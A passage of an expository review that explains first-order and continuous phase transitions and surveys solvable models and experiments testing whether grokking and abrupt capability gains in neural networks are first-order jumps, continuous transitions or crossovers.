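# First-order and continuous phase transitions as explanations of abrupt AI capability gains

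## How physics separates jumps from continuous transitions

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts using examples. Two observations about these networks have led researchers to the physics of phase transitions. The first is grokking, in which a small network fits its training data, keeps failing on new cases for a long time, and then suddenly starts getting them right. The second is emergent abilities, which larger language models (networks that learn to predict text) have and smaller ones lack. Researchers disagree about how abrupt these abilities are. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) describe some who think the jumps are real and others who attribute them to how evaluators score answers. In their account, the question matters in practice because if an ability can arrive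 without any prior signal, a model can move into a higher class of risk before anyone can prepare.

Physicists recognise two kinds of phase transition. In a first-order transition, a system jumps between two separate states, whereas in a continuous transition a new state grows from nothing. The two kinds produce different signs before and during the change, so knowing which kind occurs in a network could help an observer decide what to look for.

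### Water, magnets and the free energy

A control parameter is the quantity that an experimenter varies to drive a system through a transition, such as the temperature of a kettle of water. An order parameter is a single measured quantity whose value differs between phases, such as density for water and steam, or magnetisation (how far the atomic spins line up) for a magnet. The effective landscape is the function of the order parameter whose lowest point gives the state the system settles in. Physicists call it the free energy or, in some settings, the action. It can be pictured as a curve with valleys, and its shape changes with the control parameter.

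For water at ordinary pressure, the curve has two valleys, one at the density of the liquid and one at the much lower density of the vapour. The liquid valley is deeper below 100 °C and the vapour valley is deeper above it, so the preferred density jumps at the boiling point, where the two are equally deep. Neither valley disappears there, so careful heating can keep water liquid above 100 °C for a while. This superheated water is metastable, meaning that a barrier keeps it in a local minimum that is not the lowest one. At the boiling point, the two states can exist side by side, as bubbles in liquid or droplets in vapour. Physicists call this a mixed phase, and Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel use the same picture for neurons in their solvable model of grokking.

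When iron cools with no magnetic field around it, by contrast, its magnetisation grows without a jump. Above a critical temperature, the free-energy landscape has one valley, at zero magnetisation. As the iron cools, the floor of that valley flattens and then splits into two equally deep valleys, one for each direction in which the spins can line up. These valleys start at zero magnetisation and move apart gradually as the iron cools further.

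The same magnet can also undergo a first-order transition. *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories* (Kadanoff, 2009) describes how, below the critical temperature, reversing an external field at fixed temperature makes the magnetisation jump from one direction to the other. The jump shrinks at higher temperatures and vanishes at the critical point. The order of a transition therefore depends on both the system and the control parameter being varied, so a claim that some network "has a first-order transition" is incomplete unless the parameter is given.

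### Ehrenfest's numbers

The practice of classifying phase transitions by "order" goes back to a short paper that Paul Ehrenfest, a physicist in Leiden, presented in February 1933. Sauer translates the paper and recounts its background in *A Look Back at the Ehrenfest Classification* (2016). Willem Keesom's group in Leiden had found that the specific heat of liquid helium, the heat needed to warm it by a degree, changes sharply at about 2.19 degrees above absolute zero. This looked like a transition between two liquids, yet it involved no change in volume and no latent heat, the energy that a substance such as boiling water absorbs without getting hotter.

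Ehrenfest proposed classifying a transition by the lowest-order derivative of the free energy that is discontinuous. Entropy and volume are its first derivatives with respect to temperature and pressure. Both jump when water boils, so boiling is a first-order transition. The jump in entropy multiplied by the temperature is the latent heat. In helium, the first derivatives looked continuous but the specific heat, which comes from a second derivative, appeared to jump, so Ehrenfest called the transition second-order. The scheme also allows for third and higher orders. Ehrenfest noticed that two phases did not seem able to coexist at a second-order transition, and wrote that he wished he could explain this difference better.

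The helium transition inspired Ehrenfest's scheme but later turned out not to fit it. Sauer notes that helium's specific heat grows without limit at the transition, whereas Ehrenfest had assumed a finite step. According to Kadanoff, there are too many kinds of continuous transition for a numbering by derivatives to work, and physicists now distinguish only two classes. In first-order transitions, a basic quantity such as density or magnetisation jumps, while in continuous transitions the singular behaviour is gentler. "Second-order" is still used as another name for continuous. The machine-learning literature uses both terms, and some authors still apply Ehrenfest's derivative test literally.

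### Landau's two polynomials

Ehrenfest's scheme sorts transitions but does not explain why some systems jump and others do not. Lev Landau's theory, from 1937, gives a simple answer. Near a transition, write the landscape S as a polynomial in the order parameter m and find its lowest point. Lavie and colleagues set out the two standard cases. The first is

S = (r/2)m² + (u/4)m⁴, with u positive.

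The coefficient r depends on the control parameter and changes sign at the transition. Setting the slope to zero gives m(r + um²) = 0. When r is positive, the only solution is m = 0. When r is negative, m = 0 becomes the top of a hump, and the lowest points lie at m = ±√(−r/u). The transition is continuous because √(−r/u) grows from zero as r falls below zero.

In this polynomial, the curvature of the valley at m = 0 is r, so the valley flattens as the system approaches the transition. Random disturbances then push the system further from the bottom, and the restoring force weakens. Growing fluctuations and slow recovery are therefore warning signs of a continuous transition, at least for an observer measuring the right order parameter.

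For a first-order transition Landau's recipe needs a negative fourth-power term, and a sixth-power term to stop the curve from falling for ever:

S = (r/2)m² − (w/4)m⁴ + (v/6)m⁶, with w and v positive.

Suppose r starts large and falls. At first the only valley is at m = 0. When r reaches w²/4v, a second valley appears at a non-zero m, shallower than the first. At r = 3w²/16v the two are equally deep, and the lowest point jumps from m = 0 to m = √(3w/4v). The valley at m = 0 remains until r reaches zero.

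Between r = w²/4v and r = 0, a barrier separates the valleys, so the system's state can depend on whether r has been rising or falling. This effect is called hysteresis. The curvature at m = 0 is still positive when the jump becomes favourable, so the valley there need not flatten markedly beforehand. Lavie and colleagues also conclude that a first-order transition is harder to anticipate from smooth measures of progress.

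### A network that shows both

In a neural network, the obvious candidate for the landscape is the loss, the quantity that training is designed to reduce. It usually includes a term for prediction error, and often a penalty called weight decay, proportional to the sum of the squared weights. The error term is low when the weights are large enough to fit the data, while the penalty is lowest when they are all zero. Ziyin and Ueda (2022), in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, studied how the lowest point of the loss changes as the strength of weight decay, γ, increases.

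They worked with deep linear networks, in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and does nothing else. Such a network can compute only a linear function, but its loss is far from simple, because the weights of successive layers multiply one another. Ziyin and Ueda also offer a simplified version that replaces every weight matrix by the same number b. With the remaining constants set to convenient values, which is a choice made for illustration, the loss becomes

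loss = (b^(D+1) − 1)² + γb²,

where D is the number of hidden layers, the layers between input and output. The order parameter is b and the control parameter is γ. At b = 1 the network fits the data perfectly. At b = 0 it outputs zero whatever the input and has learned nothing.

With no hidden layer (D = 0) the best value is b = 1/(1 + γ). It shrinks smoothly as γ grows and never reaches zero, so there is no transition.

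With one hidden layer, the loss expands to b⁴ − (2 − γ)b² + 1. This is Landau's first polynomial plus a constant, and the coefficient of b² changes sign at γ = 2. The best value of b satisfies b² = 1 − γ/2 below γ = 2, falls continuously to zero at that point, and stays at zero for larger γ. The minimum loss is 1 − (1 − γ/2)² below γ = 2 and 1 above it. Its first derivative, 1 − γ/2 below the transition, falls continuously to zero, but its second derivative jumps from −1/2 to 0, so the transition is second-order by Ehrenfest's test.

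With two hidden layers, the loss is b⁶ − 2b³ + γb² + 1. The b² term is positive for every γ above zero, so b = 0 is a local minimum, and the negative b³ term plays the same role as the negative fourth-power term in Landau's theory. The other minimum starts at b = 1 when γ = 0 and moves towards zero as γ increases. At γ ≈ 1.19 it is at b ≈ 0.79, where the loss equals the loss at b = 0, and a barrier about 0.07 high separates the two minima. At larger γ, b = 0 gives the lowest loss. The transition is first-order because the first derivative of the minimum loss with respect to γ drops from about 0.63 to 0 at γ ≈ 1.19.

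The non-zero minimum persists beyond 1.19 as a metastable state, up to γ ≈ 1.42. If γ rises slowly from zero and training always moves downhill without noise, the network stays in that minimum and collapses to b = 0 only near 1.42. If γ then falls again, b stays at zero, because zero remains a local minimum all the way down. This is an extreme form of hysteresis, and only noise strong enough to carry the network over the barrier would restore what it had learned.

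*Cascading Through the Hierarchy* (Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) derives both thresholds in closed form for linear networks of any depth, and its formulas reproduce the values 1.19 and 1.42. In these formulas, the weight decay per layer at which the zero state becomes the global minimum falls in inverse proportion to the number of layers, while the value at which the non-zero minimum disappears levels off. The metastable range between them therefore takes up a growing share of the weight-decay scale as depth increases.

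### The depth theorems and their tests

Ziyin and Ueda did not rest their case on the simplified loss. They proved the corresponding results for full weight matrices, with a single output and random noise in the hidden neurons:

- With no hidden layer there is no phase transition.
- With one hidden layer there is a second-order transition, at the point where γ equals the strength of the correlation between inputs and targets.
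- With two or more hidden layers there is a first-order transition at some positive γ. They had no formula for its position.
- In the limit of infinite depth there is a "zeroth-order" transition at γ = 0, in which the minimum loss itself is discontinuous. They note that physics has no counterpart to this.

A further theorem rules out zeroth-order transitions at any finite depth. The argument also covers ordinary nonlinear networks, so their lowest attainable loss must vary continuously with weight decay. In practice, people still see the training loss jump when they change weight decay, which Ziyin and Ueda attribute to training getting stuck in local minima.

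Their experiments on linear networks agreed with the theorems. The network without a hidden layer showed no transition. With one hidden layer, the transition came near γ = 0.45, close to the predicted value, and the order parameter followed a square-root curve near the threshold. With two hidden layers, the transition came near γ = 0.15, and the size of the penalty term dropped abruptly to zero. Networks with the smooth nonlinearity tanh showed the same pattern. For the deeper tanh network, the researchers trained from three different scales of starting weights and used the lowest loss as an estimate of the true minimum. Trying several scales made sense because, in a separate test on a network with two hidden layers, small and large starting weights led to different final states over a wide range of γ. Ziyin and Ueda warn that the theory may fail for the ReLU nonlinearity, which has a kink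 at the point around which they expand the loss.

For these small networks, the order of the transition has been proved and has decent experimental support. Ersoy and Wiesner (2025) reproduced the depth rule in *Geometry of Learning*, although their abstract swaps the two orders, which the body of the paper has right. They also found additional transitions when the data had more structure. Ladewig and colleagues explain these extra transitions for linear networks with several outputs. Under a condition on the data that makes the problem solvable, each independent pattern has its own landscape and threshold, and the strongest pattern persists under the heaviest weight decay.

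A nonlinear network that classifies images of handwritten digits behaves similarly. In *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025) raised the weight decay on a network with two hidden layers and saw five pronounced jumps in error, each coinciding with a change in accuracy on particular digits. The curves for three networks with different starting weights lay on top of one another. The linear theory explains only part of this behavior. Ladewig and colleagues examined the weights from these experiments and found the expected jumps at strong weight decay but no sudden onsets at weak decay, where they judge that the linear description no longer holds.

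It is unclear how much of this carries over to grokking or emergent abilities. The control parameter in all these results is weight decay, and the theorems concern the lowest point of the loss, whereas grokking unfolds over training time and emergent abilities appear as models grow. Ziyin and Ueda also trained networks from a starting point near b = 0, with noise added to the training. In every network with a hidden layer, including the one whose transition in γ is continuous, the loss stayed on a long plateau before falling quickly. With more than one hidden layer, the loss first rose slowly, which they interpreted as the climb over a barrier. A long wait followed by a sudden drop in a training curve is therefore compatible with either a first-order or a continuous transition.

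### Telling the kinds apart

A continuous transition need not be gradual. In the network with one hidden layer, lowering γ by 1% from its threshold of 2 raises b from zero to 0.1, and lowering it by 10% raises b to 0.32. The increase is so steep at first because b follows a square-root curve, which is vertical where it starts. Someone who tried only a few values of γ would report a jump, and could not tell from the plot whether the transition was first-order or continuous.

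Strictly speaking, phase transitions exist only in the limit of infinitely large systems, and real systems are finite. Kadanoff gives the standard argument that the free energy of a finite system at non-zero temperature comes from a finite sum of smooth terms, so it has no jumps or kinks. In a small model magnet, the magnetisation passes smoothly through zero as the field reverses. Adding spins makes the change steeper, but it becomes a true discontinuity only with infinitely many spins.

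The network example has a sharp transition even though its loss depends on a single number b, because it contains no noise and only the lowest point of the landscape matters. Ladewig and colleagues note that transitions at zero noise do not require a large-system limit, and they leave open whether theirs become true thermodynamic transitions in very large networks. Ordinary training has noise, at least from the random selection of examples, and the large-system limit matters for noisy systems.

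A third possibility is a crossover, a rapid change that stays smooth however large the system becomes and so is not a phase transition. At any one size, a crossover can look identical to a transition blurred by finite size. Finite-size scaling distinguishes them by comparing systems of increasing size. A transition keeps getting sharper as the system grows, whereas the steepness of a crossover levels off. A single curve from a single network therefore cannot distinguish them, although statistical tests on many repeated runs can add evidence about whether a transition is first-order or continuous.

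The other signatures can also mislead, because recovery at a continuous transition is very slow. Ladewig and colleagues show that in the linear network with one hidden layer, the order parameter decays at the threshold only as one over the square root of time. If an experimenter changes γ too quickly near such a point, the network lags behind, and the lag can be mistaken for hysteresis. Hysteresis caused by a barrier remains when the sweep is slower, as long as noise does not carry the network over the barrier.

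| Kind of change | What the landscape does | What to look for | Effect of larger size |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order transition | Two separate minima swap places as the lowest | Coexisting states, a barrier between them, hysteresis | The jump sharpens |
| Continuous transition | One minimum flattens and moves away from zero | Growing fluctuations, slow recovery, power laws such as the square root | The onset sharpens |
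| Crossover | The minimum shifts quickly but smoothly | A steep, smooth curve | The steepness levels off |

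## What solvable network models predict

For a few simple networks, researchers can calculate the effective landscape from the architecture, the training method and the task. They can then derive the order of the transition instead of guessing it from the shape of a training curve. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) does this for two networks that can grok and finds a first-order transition in both. Other solvable models have continuous transitions.

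### One number per neuron

In the first network, the training examples come from a fixed formula. Each input x is a list of d random numbers, and the formula depends only on the input's component z along a single direction w*. The target is

y = z + ε(z³ − 3z),

where ε sets the size of the cubic part. The network has one hidden layer of N neurons. Each neuron multiplies the input by its own weights w, passes the result through an S-shaped function, and adds its share to the output.

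Rubin and colleagues train the network by gradient descent with weight decay and add random noise at every step. This procedure, known as Langevin dynamics, continues until the distribution of the weights stops changing. At this equilibrium, the distribution no longer depends on the starting weights or the length of training.

That distribution covers more than 100,000 weights in the experiments, and two approximations reduce it to a single order parameter. The first assumes that each neuron responds only to the average error of the whole network, which makes the neurons statistically independent. The second replaces the sum over training examples with an average over all possible inputs. The order parameter is each neuron's overlap with the target direction, Φ = w·w*. It is near 1 or −1 when the neuron is aligned with that direction and near zero when the neuron is insensitive to it.

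The probability of finding a neuron at overlap Φ is proportional to e^(−S), with the landscape

S(Φ) = d × [Φ²/(2σ_w²) − (2u/π)(Φ²/B)(b − 2cΦ²/B)²], where B = 1 + 2σ_w² + 2Φ².

The first term is the cost that weight decay puts on large weights, with σ_w² setting the typical size of a neuron's input weights. The second term is the reward for reducing the error. In it, b and c are the amounts of the linear and cubic parts of the target that the network has not yet learned. The strength of the reward depends on a single combination of settings, which Rubin and colleagues call the effective interaction:

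u = n²σₐ²/(σ⁴dN)

- n is the number of training examples.
- σₐ² sets the size of the output weights, whose squares average σₐ²/N before the network sees any data.
- σ² is the strength of the training noise, and σ⁴ is its square.
- d is the number of input dimensions.
- N is the number of hidden neurons.

Doubling the data or halving the noise therefore quadruples u, while widening the network lowers it. The amount of data, the noise level or the network width can each serve as the control parameter.

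The cubic part of the target helps explain why the transition is first-order. In the main experiment ε is −0.3, which gives b and c opposite signs, so the last bracket grows as Φ moves away from zero. The reward can then rise faster than Φ², which has the same effect as the negative fourth-power term in Landau's second polynomial. Ziyin and Ueda's linear network with one hidden layer, by contrast, has a continuous transition as weight decay varies.

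### Three phases

When u is small, the landscape has its minimum at Φ = 0. The neurons scatter around zero and spread more widely along w* as the network learns the linear part of the target.

At a critical value of u, about 30.2 for ε = −0.3, two more valleys, near Φ = 1 and Φ = −1, become as deep as the one at zero. Some neurons now sit in these outer valleys while the rest stay near zero. This is the mixed phase, and the neurons in the outer valleys correspond to droplets in a vapour.

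The mixed phase lasts over a range of u because the neurons affect one another through the error. When a few neurons specialise, they learn some of the cubic term. This leaves less error, so the next neuron to specialise reduces it by less. The number of specialised neurons therefore adjusts to keep the valleys equally deep. Vapour compressed in a closed container behaves similarly, since each droplet that forms relieves some of the pressure that made it form. At still larger u, the valley at zero is no longer among the deepest, and all the neurons specialise.

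The transition therefore looks first-order in a single neuron but continuous in the network's average error. Each neuron has to jump from one stable state to another, with no stable state in between. The average error depends on the fraction of neurons that have jumped, which grows from zero as the amount of data increases. The error curve has a kink where the mixed phase begins, and then falls continuously.

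### The experiment

To test the theory, Rubin and colleagues trained 200 networks at each of several sizes, using 50 random datasets. The reference size was N = 700, n = 3,000 and d = 150. They varied the noise and measured the landscape by recording the overlap of every neuron. As they scaled the networks up, the measured landscape approached the calculated one before and after the transition, and the onset of cubic learning became sharper.

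The onset came at a noise of about σ² = 0.18. With the experiment's settings, including σₐ² = 8/700, the formula for u gives 30.2 at this noise, so theory and experiment are consistent. The experiment alone locates the onset less precisely because it used noise values 0.05 apart. The calculation for this network is strictly valid only up to the transition, and Rubin and colleagues use a heuristic argument to extend it slightly further.

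The sharpening with size is the kind of evidence that finite-size scaling requires, and the measured landscape shows the separate valleys directly. Rubin and colleagues have therefore shown the order of the transition in this model rather than assuming it.

In the experiment, the specialised neurons also greatly reduced the amount of data needed. An infinitely wide network can behave like a fixed-kernel learner, which judges new inputs by a similarity measure that training never changes. Such a learner does not favour any of the roughly d³/6 cubic functions of the inputs over the others. Rubin and colleagues estimate that it would need about 500,000 examples to learn the cubic part, whereas their networks began to learn it with about 3,000. The linear part is easy to learn, and learning it points the neurons towards w*, which makes the cubic part easier to find. They conjecture, without proof,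 that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to d instead of d³.

### Modular addition

The second network learns addition modulo a prime number P, the clock-like arithmetic in which sums wrap round to zero at P. This is a standard task in research on grokking. The symmetries of the task allow the weights to be split into waves of different frequencies, each with its own copy of the same landscape. If m is the strength of a wave, the landscape for the most favourable case is proportional to

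m² − ua²m⁴ + (γ/3)m⁶,

where a measures the remaining error and equals −1 when the network has learned nothing. The effective interaction here is u = 2σₐ²P²/(Nσ⁴).

This is Landau's polynomial for a first-order transition. The coefficient of m² is fixed and positive, so zero is always a local minimum and the wave cannot grow continuously from zero. The sixth-power term comes from an extra weight penalty that Rubin and colleagues added to keep the frequencies separate and the mathematics manageable. They report that a more natural penalty gave qualitatively similar results.

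Rubin and colleagues then solved the equations numerically for P = 401 and N = 1,000. As the noise falls, the mixed phase begins at σ² ≈ 0.227 and ends at σ² ≈ 0.175, and the error shrinks by about 30% in between. These figures are theoretical predictions, since they did not train a network on this task. They note that the predicted weights match the cosine patterns Andrey Gromov found in earlier work on modular addition.

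### How far this explains grokking

Grokking usually means a change during training, but the control parameters in this theory are data, noise and width. The theory describes the state a network reaches after unlimited training and does not explain the delay before the network reaches it.

The theory also misses part of the phenomenon, because averaging over all possible inputs removes any difference between the error on training data and the error on new cases. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation "washes out" generalisation effects. In the modular addition model, the training data contain every possible sum, so no new cases remain to test.

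In an appendix, Rubin and colleagues test whether networks past the equilibrium transition also generalise late. They trained 50 networks on 600 examples for seven million passes through the data, at widths of 2,800, 1,400 and 700. The two outer valleys appeared in the measured landscape as the width fell. At a width of 700, the test error stayed flat for a long time and then dropped sharply. The narrower networks also kept improving on the cubic part for new inputs after their progress on the training inputs had slowed. So in this set-up, networks past the transition do generalise late. This is decent evidence of a link, but it comes from three widths and does not show that crossing a barrier sets the length of the delay. Rubin and colleagues describe first-order transitions as a "potential underlying mechanism" of grokking.

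Some later summaries claim more than the original work supports. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) credits it with demonstrating hysteresis, and describes one minimum for memorisation and another for generalisation, which exchange stability as regularisation or training time increases. However, the original experiments did not vary a control parameter up and then down, and training to equilibrium is meant to erase any dependence on history. Neurons in the valley at zero have not memorised anything; they are simply not aligned with the target direction. Training time appears only in the appendix, as the horizontal axis of the learning curves. The nature of the barrier is also disputed, and *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes it as entropic in this model.

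Rubin and colleagues suggest that unusual values among the weights or neuron inputs might reveal when a network is close to grokking, because a few neurons should already be in the outer valleys by chance before the transition. In their theory, however, the share of such neurons shrinks exponentially as d grows, so this warning would be weakest in the largest systems.

### Grokking without a barrier

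A model can also reproduce the delay without competing valleys. Žunkovič and Ilievski (2022), in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, studied classifiers whose test error they could calculate exactly throughout training. In their one-dimensional model, positive examples lie above ε and negative examples lie below −ε, leaving a small gap of width 2ε between the classes. The classifier has one adjustable threshold b, which starts too high and moves down during training.

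The training error reaches zero when b drops below the smallest positive example in the training set. The test error reaches zero later, when b drops below ε, because new examples can fall anywhere above ε. The interval between these two moments is the grokking time. It is shorter, on average, with more training examples, because a larger set is more likely to include one close to the edge of the gap.

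Just before the test error reaches zero, it is proportional to the time remaining. Žunkovič and Ilievski call this a second-order transition with a critical exponent of 1, the power to which the remaining time is raised. They also solved a version in which the two classes fill balls in D dimensions, and found an exponent of (D + 1)/2. In three dimensions, the error falls as the square of the remaining time, so it levels off as it approaches zero. If the examples are concentrated near the surface of the balls, the exponent is smaller and the final drop is steeper.

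This is a continuous transition in a weaker sense than Landau's. Without the optional penalty on absolute weight size, the training loss is a bowl of fixed shape, and the threshold moves smoothly towards the bottom. The error curve has a sharp point because the threshold passes the last possible example. The bowl never flattens, so the usual warning signs of a continuous transition need not appear.

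Žunkovič and Ilievski tested the exponents on a larger model that learned one step of a cellular automaton, a row of cells in which each cell's next value depends on its neighbours. They first fixed the part of the model that gathers information about the neighbours. With three random choices of this part, the measured exponents were 0.85, 0.75 and 0.84, and a formula linking the exponent to the data distribution held reasonably well in two cases. With a part hand-designed to pick out exactly the right neighbours, the error jumped by a quarter because each cell has four possible neighbourhoods, and they classed this jump as a first-order transition. When they trained the whole model, the exponent was about 2.5 without a weight penalty and between 0.7 and 0.9 with one.

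The same task can therefore produce a jump or a continuous fall, depending on the features the classifier receives. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) similarly concludes from the wider literature that delayed generalisation need not imply a phase transition of any particular order.

### Two forms of attention

The model that Lavie and colleagues solved is the closest of these to a language model. It has a single attention layer, which lets each position in a text draw on information from other positions. Its task is to output, at every position, the token (unit of text) that came just before it. This copying is the first step of an induction head, a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and repeats what followed it.

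Lavie and colleagues averaged over the network's weights to obtain a landscape for the attention pattern. The control parameter is the number of training sequences, P. Two order parameters describe the pattern. One measures pooling, in which a position attends equally to the whole sequence, and the other measures copying, in which it attends only to the previous token.

Linear attention, one of the two methods compared for turning raw attention scores into weights, uses the scores directly, so the weights can be positive, negative or zero. Reversing the signs of all the attention weights and output weights together leaves the network's output unchanged. The landscape therefore has the same symmetry as a magnet without an external field, and attention can grow continuously from zero. Pooling appears first, in a continuous transition at about P = 23.

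Copying then takes over at around P = 322 through a crossover. The landscape contains a weak term that couples copying to pooling, so a little copying is present as soon as pooling begins. This term acts like a small external field on a magnet, smoothing out what would otherwise be a second transition.

Softmax attention, the standard form in language models, forces the weights at each position to be positive and sum to one. Attention can no longer be zero or change sign, which removes the symmetry. Pooling becomes the default, and copying can increase only as pooling decreases, so only one free order parameter remains.

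Losing the symmetry allows a first-order transition but does not guarantee one. The transition also depends on how the benefit of copying compares with the penalty from weight decay. Softmax favours one position among many only when the raw scores differ greatly, and weight decay penalises large scores. This penalty rises steeply at first and then levels off, whereas the benefit of copying starts small and accelerates. A half-formed copying pattern is therefore worse than either extreme, which creates a barrier between a weak-copying valley and a strong-copying one. The two valleys are equally deep near P = 300, where the preferred state jumps from one to the other.

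The threshold for linear attention is 23 sequences, although one passage in the paper puts the onset at about 100. The formula gives 23 for the experiments' settings (sequences of 25 tokens, a vocabulary of 5 and a noise strength of 30) if the weight scales equal 1, and the same values reproduce the figure of 322. In the trained networks, attention departs from zero just above 20 sequences, and pooling is well established by 100.

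Lavie and colleagues checked the theory by training ten networks at each of 14 values of P. They used Adam, a standard training algorithm, and then continued with Langevin sampling. Both methods gave order parameters close to the predictions, including the jump for softmax. In further runs with different sequence lengths and vocabularies, the boundaries were roughly where the formulas predicted.

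The Langevin runs started from the Adam solutions, so they were not a fully independent search for the best state. With linear attention, some Adam runs got stuck at a higher loss, and Lavie and colleagues left those out of the Adam results. With softmax, every run reached the global minimum. This is slightly surprising, because a first-order transition might be expected to leave some networks trapped in a higher-loss minimum. Possibly they escaped because training moves through the full space of weights, where there may be a path around the barrier. The experiments do not test for hysteresis, since separate networks were trained at each P. The evidence for a first-order transition is the calculated landscape and the observed jump. As in Rubin and colleagues' model, the transition occurs as the amount of data changes, so this evidence does not address when copying appears during training.

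## Experiments on the order of the grokking transition

Grokking involves a jump between separate states in some solvable models but not in others, and most of these models leave out the delay that makes grokking unusual. Experiments on trained networks include the delay, which makes it hard to tell whether a network that fails on new cases has settled in a stable state or only needs more training.

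### Enlarging the task

Finite-size scaling compares systems that differ only in size. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi and colleagues use the modulus p in addition modulo p as the size. They argue that a larger p gives a larger version of the same task, whereas a wider or deeper network would be a different kind of system. They use the same two-layer transformer throughout. The control parameter is the training fraction f, the share of the p² possible sums that the network sees during training.

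A first sweep covered 13 primes from 53 to 251 and ten training fractions, with 50 runs per combination, each starting from different random weights. A second sweep focused on the boundary, with six primes from 149 to 397 and 11 fractions between 0.36 and 0.46.

The order parameter describes how the network represents the sums internally. Just before its output, the network turns each held-out sum into a list of 128 numbers. If it has organised the sums by a simple rule, these lists vary mainly along a few directions. Bi and colleagues divide the variance along the five strongest directions by the variance along all the others, take the logarithm, and average the result over the last 40 measurements of each run. The order parameter therefore describes the network's state at the end of a run, not how fast it got there.

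The order parameter rose more steeply with f as p increased. Two further measurements test whether this sharpening comes from a transition or a crossover.

A magnet's susceptibility is how strongly its magnetisation responds to a small field. At equilibrium, it is proportional to the size of the random fluctuations. Bi and colleagues use the variance of the order parameter across the 50 runs as a stand-in for susceptibility. The peak susceptibility keeps growing with system size at a transition but levels off at a crossover. The researchers fitted a formula for each case and compared the two using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which scores how well a formula fits given its number of adjustable constants. The formula for a growing peak scored better by 11.4 points in the first sweep and 16.8 in the second. A difference of more than 10 is conventionally considered strong evidence.

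The other measurement is the Binder cumulant,

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²),

where m is the order parameter and the angle brackets denote an average over runs. Doubling every m leaves U unchanged, so U reflects the shape of the distribution and not its scale. At a critical point, this shape is almost the same for every system size, so the curves of U against f should all cross at one place. According to *Subsystem Symmetries and Fracton Models in Quantum Error Correction* (2026), the absence of a common crossing could indicate a crossover. Bi and colleagues found a cluster of crossings near f = 0.39 in the first sweep and near 0.42 in the second, where the spread was only a third as large. Neither sweep showed a significant drift with p.

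This is decent evidence for a transition, but Bi and colleagues tested only one crossover formula, and their largest p is less than eight times their smallest, so they could not distinguish a peak that keeps growing from one that levels off beyond p = 397. They also could not determine how fast the transition sharpens, since estimates of the relevant exponent ranged from 0.5 to 3.0 depending on which sizes they compared.

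Some networks on the larger tasks may also have failed to generalize only because training ended too soon. Each run had at most 40,000 steps of 512 examples. At f = 0.4, that allows more than 13,000 passes through the training data for p = 53 but only about 320 for p = 397. The boundary was higher in the second sweep, which used larger primes. This would fit the explanation, but the finer spacing of the fractions could also account for the higher boundary.

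### Conflicting signs of the order

Two states coexist at a first-order transition, so repeated runs near the boundary should fall into two groups, which makes the Binder cumulant U dip sharply. For example, if a fifth of the runs end at one large value of m and the rest end near zero, then ⟨m⁴⟩ is five times ⟨m²⟩², and U = 1 − 5/3 ≈ −0.67.

In the first sweep, the lowest value of U, extrapolated to infinite p, was close to zero (0.001 ± 0.157), which weakly suggests a continuous transition. In the second sweep, U fell below zero for the two largest primes and the extrapolated minimum was −0.67 ± 0.11, which suggests a first-order transition. However, when Bi and colleagues looked at the 50 outcomes directly, they found a single peak at every point near the boundary.

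Neither sign is decisive. A few outlying runs can push U below zero because the fourth power in U gives them extra weight. One of the two tests for separate groups required similar numbers of runs in each group, so it would have missed a small second group. The other test should have detected such a group if it was well separated. *Frustration without Glass* (2026) notes, for a physical model, that a single peak does not prove that a transition is continuous. Bi and colleagues leave the order of the transition unresolved, which seems right.

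### A search for the barrier

Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, looked for a barrier directly. They used a one-layer transformer and three arithmetic tasks modulo 67, with half of the examples for training. For each combination of training loss and test accuracy, they estimated the entropy, which is the logarithm of the volume of weight space that produces that combination. A barrier would appear as a dip in entropy between networks that memorise and networks that generalise.

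Zhang and colleagues computed the entropy with a method from molecular simulation, because picking weights at random would almost never produce a network with low training loss. The method moves the weights like particles and pushes them away from combinations they have already visited. After tens of millions of updates, it visits all combinations about equally often, and the accumulated push gives the entropy.

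On the two tasks that networks can learn, x + y and x² + y, the entropy did not dip between low and high test accuracy. At low training loss, generalising networks filled more of the space than memorising ones. The test accuracy with the highest entropy also changed continuously as the training loss fell. Zhang and colleagues conclude that grokking is not a first-order transition.

"Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?" proposes that grokking resembles the slow relaxation of glass. A liquid that cools too fast solidifies before its atoms can arrange themselves, and the resulting glass then slowly moves towards a more stable state. Similarly, training may reduce the loss so quickly that the network reaches a memorising solution first. The gradients there are very small, so the network moves only slowly towards the more numerous generalising solutions.

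Two further experiments fit this account. When Zhang and colleagues fixed the overall size of the weights, which suppresses grokking, training stayed close to the highest-entropy curve. They also turned their sampling method into a training algorithm. A network trained this way generalised after about 2,000 steps, roughly as many as with the standard algorithm, but its test accuracy lagged only slightly behind its training accuracy. So the delay depends on how the training algorithm moves through weight space. Neither experiment shows that the network behaves like a glass in quantitative detail, and Zhang and colleagues leave that question for future work.

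Zhang and colleagues also say that their results overturn those of Rubin and colleagues, which overstates the case. Rubin and colleagues' theory is compatible with a smooth path in test accuracy, because its valleys describe single neurons and the average error changes continuously in the mixed phase. The experiments also differed. Rubin and colleagues varied data, noise and width under weight decay, whereas Zhang and colleagues fixed the data and counted all weights within preset bounds equally. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the different architecture and data probably explain the disagreement.

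A continuous curve against training loss also does not rule out a jump in response to some other control parameter, which weakens the argument from continuity. Training loss is analogous to energy. When water boils at constant pressure, each bit of added energy turns a little more liquid into vapour, so the average density changes continuously with energy even though it jumps with temperature.

The missing dip is better evidence against a single barrier between memorising and generalising, at least for these tasks. But two networks with similar loss and accuracy can have very different weights, so a map of only those two quantities could still miss a barrier.

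### Trapping networks on purpose

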